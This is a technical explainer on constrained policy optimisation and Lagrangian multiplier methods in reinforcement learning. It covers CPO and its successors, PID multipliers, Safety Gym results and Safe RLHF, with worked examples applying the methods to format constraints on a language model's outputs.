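At each iteration, CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward that meets two conditions:

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d, and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the surrogate cost under the threshold. The second limits how far the policy can move in one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous policy π_k. The policies that meet the second condition form the trust region, an idea CPO takes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained method from 2015.

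Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO simplifies it. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the reward, b the gradient of the cost, and c the current cost minus the threshold. For small steps, reward and cost are nearly linear in x. The divergence is nearly quadratic, because both its value and its slope are zero at x = 0. The problem becomes

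maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. This problem has thousands of unknowns, but its dual has only two, a multiplier λ for the cost and a multiplier κ for the distance moved. Once the algorithm has found them, the step is

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / κ.

The bracketed term is the gradient of the reward minus λ times the cost, so each CPO step is a step on a weighted reward. Unlike a primal-dual method, CPO calculates λ from scratch at every update.

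For example, suppose a policy has two parameters that raise the reward equally, but only the first raises the cost, so g = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0). If H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, the step can be at most 0.2 long.

| Cost relative to the threshold | Change in first parameter | Change in second parameter | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 below | +0.141 | +0.141 | 0 |
| 0.10 below | +0.100 | +0.173 | 0.42 |
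| at the threshold | 0 | +0.200 | 1 |
| 0.10 above | −0.100 | +0.173 | 1.58 |

When the cost is far enough below the threshold, it doesn't affect CPO's step. As the gap narrows, λ rises and the step turns towards the parameter that doesn't affect the cost. If the cost is more than 0.2 above the threshold, no step inside the trust region can bring it back to the threshold. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows, regardless of the reward. In this example, the recovery step lowers the first parameter by 0.2.

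Because the linear and quadratic formulas are approximations, CPO uses a line search to check each proposed step against the sampled estimates and shorten it until the conditions hold. Inverting H would take too much computation for a large network, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H.

The last component is cost shaping. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, for instance within 20 steps. This addition deliberately makes the constraint stricter, unlike the potentials that leave the best policy unchanged. The stricter constraint leaves a margin for the approximation errors, and the added cost gives the algorithm a signal before the first violation.

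### What the guarantee amounts to

The abstract of the CPO paper promises "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The guarantee is Proposition 2, which limits the cost after an update to

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee allows a policy that is in violation at every step. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the permitted excess to about 5,600 and the maximum total to 200.

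ε depends on the update and could be well below 1, since it shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But it is a maximum over all states, so one rarely visited state can keep it high. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, limiting the excess to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than the value in the experiments. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that in theory never violates the constraint, but they did not use it because its steps would be too small.

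Proposition 2 also assumes that the algorithm solves the surrogate problem exactly, with correct advantages. In theory, "near" means that the excess over the threshold has a finite bound, which shrinks with the step size. Experiments are needed to show whether CPO keeps robots close to the threshold at practical step sizes.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle with a radius of 10 or 15, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip that extends 2.5 or 3 units either side of the centre. In Gather, it earns 10 points for each apple it picks up and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid on Circle only. The policy networks had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. They ran each point-mass task with five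 random seeds and each of the others with ten.

Unconstrained training with TRPO exceeded the limits, which confirms that the constraints conflicted with the reward. CPO held the cost close to its threshold in all five combinations, and almost exactly at it for the point mass. A primal-dual baseline with the same kind of trust region usually met the constraint by the end of training but violated it earlier. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

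Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could substantially reduce its reward. The baseline's performance also depended on the multiplier's learning rate, and Achiam and colleagues tried only two values, 0.001 and 0.01. A better-tuned baseline might have done better, and CPO did less well against Lagrangian methods in later tests (see "Self-adjusting multipliers in the Safety Gym experiments").

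Most of the reported costs include the cost-shaping term because the algorithm constrained the shaped cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO slightly exceeded the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the excess.

Achiam and colleagues also trained the ant on Circle with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, it maximised reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. The invoice model in the two-behaviour example switches in a similar way when λ passes 0.35, but the ant also has to learn how to run. A penalty strong enough to restrain it once it runs fast may stop it from exploring while it is still clumsy. CPO avoids this because λ is zero while the cost is well below the threshold. The experiment does not rule out a good weight between 1 and 5, but finding one would take more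 training runs, and the search might have to be repeated for each new robot.

### Projections and barriers

A weakness of CPO is that its recovery step does not optimise reward. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) replaced this step with a two-stage update in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step for reward and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised constraint. The second stage works whether or not the current policy is over the limit. When the current policy is within the limit, PCPO has the same loose worst-case bound as CPO.

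Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks, with five runs each. On average, it had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the best existing methods. Some later tests did not show the same gain in reward. In the 2026 comparison described below, PCPO's reward on an ant task was 1,729, compared with 3,056 for CPO, and both methods were within the limit.

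*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) explains why CPO tends to oscillate around the threshold and overshoot it. CPO's estimates of the cost advantage are noisy, and the constraint affects the update only when the policy is already close to the limit. Likewise, in the two-parameter example, λ stays at zero until the remaining room falls below 0.141. A small error in the estimated cost at that point can take the policy over the limit.

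The C-TRPO algorithm changes how the trust region measures distance. It adds a barrier term, weighted by a parameter β, that grows steeply as a proposed policy approaches the cost limit. Steps towards the limit therefore count as longer than steps parallel to it, so the policy begins to turn earlier. As β approaches zero, the update becomes the same as CPO's. If the policy does exceed the limit, C-TRPO reduces the cost to 80% of the limit before optimising reward again, which prevents the policy from hovering at the limit.

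Every policy in such a trust region would be safe if the costs were known exactly, but the algorithm has to estimate the barrier from samples, so violations still occur. Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run. C-TRPO's reward was competitive with that of the leading methods. It ended training within the cost limit, whereas CPO ended above it. C-TRPO's total excess cost during training was notably lower than that of the other high-reward methods. P3O, a penalty method, had less excess cost than C-TRPO but also a lower reward.

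### Limiting the probability of a violation

All of these methods limit an average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead limits the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds a level ℓ. One way to do this is to run CPO with a cost of 1 for an episode that exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. An output contract becomes a constraint in the same way. But rare violations are hard to measure. If 2% of episodes are violations, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, or 22% of the expected count. If the rate is 0.2%, the batch contains about 2, and the standard deviation is about 70% of the expected count.

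Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution and any x > 0,

P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²).

Setting x = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most p gives

ℓ − μ ≥ σ · √(1/p − 1).

For p = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be seven standard deviations below the limit. To estimate the variance with CPO's methods, Canary adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. It then applies a CPO-style update to the new constraint.

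Tangri and Calliess ran 30 seeds on three tasks: an ant with a limited battery, a point robot avoiding hazards and a walk across a frozen lake. They included CPO with the 0-or-1 cost and CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. Each table cell gives the violation rate in the second half of training (the target was 2%), followed by the reward.

| Task | CPO with 0-or-1 cost | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
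|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with battery | 3.0%, 203 | 3.8%, 123 | 0.2%, 81 |
| Point robot | 6.0%, 12.1 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 1.1%, 4.0 |
| Frozen lake | 4.1%, 0.96 | 2.0%, 0.93 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

CPO with a 0-or-1 cost missed the target on average in every task. Only 7% of its frozen-lake runs met the target, and none of its runs on the other tasks did. Canary met the target in 100%, 87% and 87% of runs, but earned considerably less reward. On the point robot, CVaR-CPO was as reliable as Canary and earned somewhat more reward on average.

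A normal distribution would have been a poor basis for choosing a margin smaller than seven standard deviations. With the mean and standard deviation that the ant reached, it would give a violation probability of around one in a billion, but the actual rate was 0.2%. None of the ant or point-robot runs fully satisfied the Cantelli constraint, but the inequality is conservative enough that nearly all of them still met the 2% target.

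The method suits only some output contracts. For a token budget, the length of every response is informative. Using Cantelli's inequality to keep the chance of exceeding 1,000 tokens to 5% would require a mean at least 4.36 standard deviations below the budget. If the standard deviation were 150 tokens, the mean could be at most about 346. For valid JSON, the cost is already 0 or 1, so requiring P(C ≥ 1) ≤ p through the same inequality reduces to requiring a violation rate of at most p, and the estimates are as noisy as before.

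*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean and variance in a related way to limit the highest cost a robot incurs at any single step of an episode.

### A return to simpler updates

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, abandon the matrix H and go back to a primal-dual method. They keep the slowly changing multiplier but add a correction that acts only while the cost is over the limit. The weight on the cost becomes

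λ + α · (excess cost) / ‖∇g‖²,

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's parameters and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The division accounts for how quickly the cost responds to a change in the parameters. To remove an excess of 5, the policy needs to move a distance of 5 if the slope is 1, but only 0.5 if the slope is 10. A correction that ignored the slope could be too weak in the first case or overshoot in the second. Since the extra term vanishes once the cost is within the limit, it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

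Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives the final reward followed by the cost for five of the tasks.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056, 19.6 | 3,043, 18.0 | 3,232, 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213, 18.3 | 5,451, 15.9 | 6,497, 18.0 |
| CarGoal | 26.7, 27.4 | 23.1, 28.3 | 27.1, 24.0 |
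| PointButton | 7.0, 25.0 | 6.5, 28.9 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.6, 26.9 | 19.3, 24.8 | 23.8, 23.7 |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. C-TRPO exceeded it on three, despite a trust region meant to contain only safe policies, and CPO exceeded it on at least four. But on HalfCheetah, which rewards running and limits speed, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 at almost the same cost. Belouadah and colleagues also chose different values of α for the running and navigation tasks, which may have helped their method. Even so, the results suggest that CPO's second-order calculations are not necessary to control the cost well. CSPO's correction relies on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to obtain when violations are rare, and this limitation matters for output contracts.

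### What CPO would require of a language model

The robots' policy networks had thousands of parameters, whereas language models have billions. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Conjugate gradients avoid storing H, but every update needs several multiplications by it, each requiring further passes through the model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TRPO as difficult to scale for this reason, and CPO has the same problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that CPO is also more complex to implement than PPO with a Lagrangian penalty.

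CPO also needs estimates of two advantages, one for reward and one for cost, which came from separate critic networks in the robot experiments. For a language model, a second critic would add considerably to the memory that PPO already needs. GRPO could replace both critics by comparing responses within a group, because a parser can score each response for format and a grader can score it for content.

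The trust region itself is less of an obstacle. PPO and GRPO already approximate one by clipping probability ratios. *TROLL* (2025) uses a differentiable projection to enforce a limit on the divergence at each token while training a language model. This limits how much the model changes, but not the cost of its outputs.

CPO's bound would also apply differently to text generation. If a whole response counts as a single action, the states are just the prompts, which do not depend on the policy. The surrogate cost then equals the true cost, so the excess in Proposition 2 disappears. Setting γ = 0 in the formula gives the same result. Errors from sampling and from the linear approximation would remain.

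CPO's main attraction, that it stays near the constraint limit throughout training, also matters less for text. A robot that breaks a constraint during training may injure someone, whereas a malformed invoice record only goes to a parser and gets a bad score. A company mostly needs the final model to meet the limit. Staying near it throughout would still let the company stop training at any point, but this may not justify the extra computation.

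There seems to be no published example of a language model trained with CPO itself. The closest is a system that answers questions with a cheap model and an expensive one, which *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* describes (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025). After each round, a small policy network either accepts one model's answer or starts another round. Si and colleagues trained this network with a CPO-style step to minimise spending while keeping a set level of reliability, and reduced costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-saving methods. The network has three layers of 64 units, about the size of the robot policies, and training it doesn't change the weights of either language model.

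## Self-adjusting multipliers in the Safety Gym experiments

CPO computes a new multiplier for every update. A primal-dual method instead carries one multiplier over from batch to batch and corrects it a little each time. The training loop has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of rollouts with the current policy, and record each one's reward and cost.
2. Raise λ if the average cost is over the threshold, and lower it (but never below zero) if the cost is under.
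3. Estimate each action's advantage for reward, A_R, and for cost, A_C, and combine them as (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
4. Improve the policy on the combined advantage with PPO or another ordinary algorithm, and start again.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update steady. At λ = 9, the reward gets a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9. Without the division, a large multiplier could change the policy so much in one step that learning breaks down. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, combines the advantages this way and starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the equivalent page for another library, warns that large values for these two settings may lead to low reward and small ones to violations.

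### A few updates by hand

Suppose the invoice model starts with behaviour A, which breaks the format on 20% of records, and that λ starts at 0. The threshold is 5% and the step size is 1, so λ changes by exactly the measured excess. The policy needs time to respond. As a simple stand-in for training, let the violation rate change in each round by half the difference between 0.35 and λ, staying between 0 and 20%. (At 0.35, behaviours A and B earn the same.)

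In round 1 the excess is 15 percentage points, so λ rises to 0.15. That is still too low to make A unattractive, so the model breaks the format just as often in round 2, and λ rises to 0.30. In round 3 it rises to 0.45. The penalty for a violation now exceeds the benefit, and the violation rate falls by 0.05 (half of 0.10), to 15%. The excess in round 4 is 10 points, which raises λ to 0.55.

| Round | Measured violation rate | λ after the update |
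|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0% | 0.35 |
| 12 | 6.3% | 0.29 |
| 14 | 10.3% | 0.38 |

The model meets the limit exactly in round 5, but λ is then at its highest, so training keeps pushing the violation rate down until it reaches zero. The rate stays there for five rounds, while the model gives up accuracy for no benefit. λ eventually falls far enough for the model to use A again, but λ keeps falling, and violations climb to twice the limit. The rate then keeps swinging between zero and about 10%.

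### Why the multiplier is late

After round 4, λ equals the sum of all the errors, 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10. It falls only when the violation rate is below the threshold. For an output contract, λ falls slowly because the violation rate can be at most 5 points below a 5% threshold but as much as 95 points above it. Offsetting the first round's error alone takes three rounds with no violations.

In control engineering, integral control means correction based on accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised the standard multiplier update as integral control in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. In their plots of a simulated robot's training, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The multiplier peaked as the cost fell back to its limit, as it does in round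 5.

The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. John Platt and Alan Barr showed in 1988 that if x stands for the parameters, f for the loss to be minimised, g for the excess cost and α for the multiplier's learning rate, the two updates together behave like

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The last term pulls the system back towards the limit, like a spring, and the middle term damps the motion. If A is positive definite, the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint, though it may oscillate first. In the invoice example, both behaviours' scores are straight lines, so there is no damping and the oscillations never stop.

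Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many policies that violate the constraint during training. A faster multiplier might reduce these violations, but the proofs might then no longer apply.

### The 2019 benchmark

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the suite and the first comparison on it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each task uses one of three robots: a point that moves on a plane, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged "Doggo". The robot has to reach a series of goals, press the highlighted button or push a box to a target, while hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving "gremlins" get in its way. Every episode has a new random layout.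 The three robots, three objectives and two obstacle densities make 18 constrained tasks.

An unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost at each time step. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a robot could spend an average of 2.5% of its time in unsafe situations. Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO and TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO, with three random seeds per task. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, relative to unconstrained PPO.

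| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, while CPO missed it on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the original CPO paper, whose first author, Joshua Achiam, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. They attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned cost shaping that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017, which may have contributed to the failure.

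The ranking depends on a rule Ray and colleagues set in advance, that any agent over the limit is worse than any agent within it. On reward alone, CPO was far ahead. On the Doggo tasks, the Lagrangian agents stayed within the limit but achieved almost nothing, with reward scores of 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.05 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO exceeded the limit on those tasks by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and caution against taking the results as the best each could do.

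### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replaced the multiplier update with a PID controller, the device that regulates temperature or speed in much industrial equipment. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch, with average cost J_C, the algorithm computes

- Δ = J_C − d, the current error
- I ← max(0, I + Δ), the accumulated error
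- ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C), the latest increase in cost

and sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The engineer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard method. The proportional term responds to a violation at once and disappears as soon as the violation does. In the spring equation it adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, where β is the term's strength. This matrix is never negative, so it can only add friction. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if it is still under the limit, but does not respond to falling costs, so that it doesn't slow their decrease.

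The integral term is necessary because the proportional and derivative terms are zero when the cost stays exactly at its limit. In the invoice example, a multiplier of 0.35 is still required to keep the cost there. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 to this example makes λ peak at 0.50 in round 3 instead of 0.55 in round 4. The violation rate then dips to about 1%, rises no higher than 5.9% and settles at 5%.

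In most of the Safety Gym tasks, Stooke and colleagues saw the standard method's costs oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly. On a Doggo task with buttons, proportional control damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. They also tried a wide range of integral gains on four tasks, averaging four runs per setting. Adding a proportional term reduced total violation during training on all four tasks for every integral gain below 0.1. On one of the harder tasks, adding the term also produced combinations of high reward and low violation that the standard method didn't achieve at any setting.

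Raising the integral gain alone removed the oscillations too, but it lowered the reward. With K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one batch to the next, and at the upper extreme the robot learned almost nothing about its task. A moderate integral gain with a proportional term kept the weight fairly steady, so the robot could learn from reward in every batch.

For an output contract, noise limits how strong the new terms can be. At a true violation rate of 5%, the measured rate in a batch of 512 records has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, and the difference between two batches has one of about 1.4 points. A large K_D would mostly amplify this noise. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms over many batches and measured the increase in cost over 15 iterations.

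The gains also depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, the right multiplier and gains are ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training then ran almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GRPO's normalisation of advantages also changes what a multiplier means, but with less desirable results (see "Format adherence as a constraint in Constrained GRPO").

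### The augmented Lagrangian

An older remedy leaves the multiplier update alone and changes the policy's objective. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell each proposed it in 1969. In addition to the usual linear term, the algorithm subtracts a quadratic penalty,

(c/2) · max(0, J_C − d)²,

where c is a fixed coefficient. The slope of this penalty is c times the excess, so the total weight on cost becomes λ + c · (excess). With c = 2, the weight in the invoice model's first round is 0.15 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.45 instead of 0.15, and the model starts to abandon behaviour A two rounds earlier. Once the rate is back to 5%, the extra weight is gone.

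A quadratic penalty without a multiplier would leave a permanent violation. The invoice model needs a total weight of 0.35, and with c = 10 the penalty reaches that weight only when the excess is 3.5 points, so the violation rate would settle at 8.5%. With λ = 0.35 as well, the penalty removes part of the tie between mixtures of A and B, so every mixture that breaks the format on more than 5% of records scores lower than the permitted ones. A fixed reward for each record cannot do this, because the penalty depends on the average over the batch.

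The quadratic penalty adds the same friction as a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues prefer their proportional term because the penalty also adds c · g · ∇²g to A, and this can be negative and cancel some of the friction. The correction in CSPO, the 2026 method that takes the slope of the cost into account, is closely related to the quadratic penalty. Belouadah and colleagues explain that their algorithm reduces to a quadratic penalty plus a multiplier if the slope is ignored.

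### Later tests

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much the multiplier's value matters. They used four point-robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained PPO at 25 fixed values of λ with ten seeds and plotted final reward and cost against λ. The best λ differed between tasks, with no pattern that would help an engineer guess it, and reward dropped quickly at higher values.

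They also found that reward and cost were related almost linearly, as in the two-behaviour example. This could explain some of the sensitivity.

The standard self-adjusting multiplier matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two, Button and Push, although in theory no multiplier should beat the best fixed one by much. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning. A multiplier that starts near zero lets the robot learn its task first and correct its safety afterwards, while a robot under the full penalty from the beginning learns more cautiously. Similarly, a fixed penalty stopped the ant in the CPO experiments from learning to run.

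PID control performed worse than it did in 2020. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with a proportional-integral version, using six seeds. The table shows the best reward within the limit, and then the share of training time spent over the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Standard update | Proportional-integral update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0, 44.7% | 47.8, 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8, 47.3% | never reached the limit |
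| Button | 5.2, 24.4% | 4.2, 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0, 20.8% | 3.6, 2.2% |

They tested only one pair of gains, K_P = K_I = 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The comparison is therefore better evidence that gains are hard to choose than of what proportional control can do. The small integral gain may also be why the multiplier never grew large enough on the Goal task.

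The methods that Belouadah and colleagues compared on nine tasks included the standard method, PID control and APPO, a version of PPO with a quadratic penalty. Each cell shows reward, then cost. The cost limit is again 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,190, 25.3 | 2,961, 24.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,798, 24.2 | 1,771, 23.1 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 | 1,230, 23.6 |
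| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 26.0, 25.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 23.1, 24.3 |

PID control was the best of the three on the running tasks and by far the worst at reaching goals. On the goal tasks, it kept the cost near the limit but lost most of the reward. It failed in the opposite way in the other study, even though both teams used the OmniSafe library. Unsuitable gains could explain both results. The quadratic penalty was more consistent than PID control but seldom the best.

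CPO also did much better in this comparison than in the first benchmark in 2019, though it still looks less reliable than PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four of the nine tasks, three times by less than 2. CPO exceeded it on at least four, by between 2 and 8.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several constraints, and the costs followed their limits stably only in a narrow range of gains. An output contract that requires valid JSON, certain tags and a maximum length would also have several multipliers.

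Researchers have recently proposed ways to reduce the tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a limit equal to the current cost and tighten it smoothly to the real limit. For the invoice model, the temporary limit might be 20% at first, 11% after four rounds and under 6% after ten, so that λ does not grow large while the model is still learning the format. They also keep a running estimate of the other influences on the cost, such as the pressure from reward, and correct for them. In the best cases, the method reduced the rate of violations by 74% and the average cost by 67%.

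For a given policy, the multiplier λ that minimises the Lagrangian is normally either zero or the highest value allowed. Engineers often set such a maximum (see "Token budgets for reasoning models"). *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective for λ so that the optimal value can lie between the two.

### Training to a stricter threshold

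Even with a well-damped multiplier, the final policy ends up slightly above or below the limit. If the contract allows 5% violations, training for 4% is a natural precaution.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, gave this practice a theoretical basis. Their algorithm tightens every constraint by a margin κ and runs a primal-dual method on the stricter problem. If the method's error is no larger than κ, the result satisfies the original constraint exactly. They proved that the algorithm can come within ε of the best reward with no violation using on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier result. "No violation" here means only that the expected cost stays within its limit.

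The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions and a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. It applies to an average over the whole run, not to the final version of a neural network. If that network's violation rate is still swinging between zero and 10%, a margin of one percentage point will not help much, and the multiplier needs damping first.

A margin of κ reduces the objective by roughly the multiplier times κ, so a one-point margin lowers the invoice model's accuracy by 0.35 points. The stricter problem must also remain solvable, so a threshold of zero leaves no room for a margin.

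Spoor and colleagues also suggest dealing with oscillation by saving versions of the policy during training and deploying the best. But a version chosen because it measured 4.9% was probably lucky, and its true rate may be over 5%. In a fresh test on 2,000 records, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. A model with a true rate of 4% would measure above 5% in about one such test in a hundred, so a one-point margin is enough to make the test useful.

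## Limits on learned scores in chat models

Suppose the invoice model must also write a short note to the supplier when a total looks wrong, and the note must not be rude. No parser can check for rudeness, so the usual substitute is a second model, trained on human judgements, that scores the note. The primal-dual loop (see "Self-adjusting multipliers in the Safety Gym experiments") can use this score as its cost unchanged, but the limit then applies to a prediction of what people would think of the note.

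Researchers developed this approach for chat assistants, where the cost usually stands for harmful content. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Most reward models assume that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

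If the first response scores 2 points more than the second, the predicted probability that a rater picks it is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score gives the same predictions. This is harmless for a reward, but a limit such as "the average cost must be below zero" is meaningless until the zero point is defined.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fixed the zero point of the learned harm score by collecting two kinds of judgement. Annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators also agreed more often when the two questions were separated,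 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels by minimising

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l),

where w is the more harmful response of a pair, l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the ordinary comparison. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero. A positive cost therefore means that the model considers the response harmful.

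Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to ensure this, so they limited the average cost instead. This would have limited the violation rate if each cost were 0 or 1, but their cost scores can be negative. If half the responses score +4 and half score −10, the average of −3 meets the strictest limit in their experiments, even though the cost model classifies the half that score +4 as harmful. A count of schema errors avoids this problem because valid records score zero and cannot cancel out invalid ones.

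The multiplier follows a slightly unusual rule:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ · (average cost − threshold).

This keeps λ positive but makes it slow to rise from a small value. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 5, one update raises λ by 22% if it starts at 1, but by only 2% if it starts at 0.1.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new responses and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the training prompts. They set the threshold for the average cost at 0 in the first round and −3 after that.

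Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. In pairwise human comparisons, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The human labels matter because the cost model classified only 86% of test responses correctly in the third round, so it could not have reliably measured a rate as low as 2.45%.

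Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. The seven values were widely spaced, and one in between might have done better, so this is weak evidence that no fixed weight would have worked.

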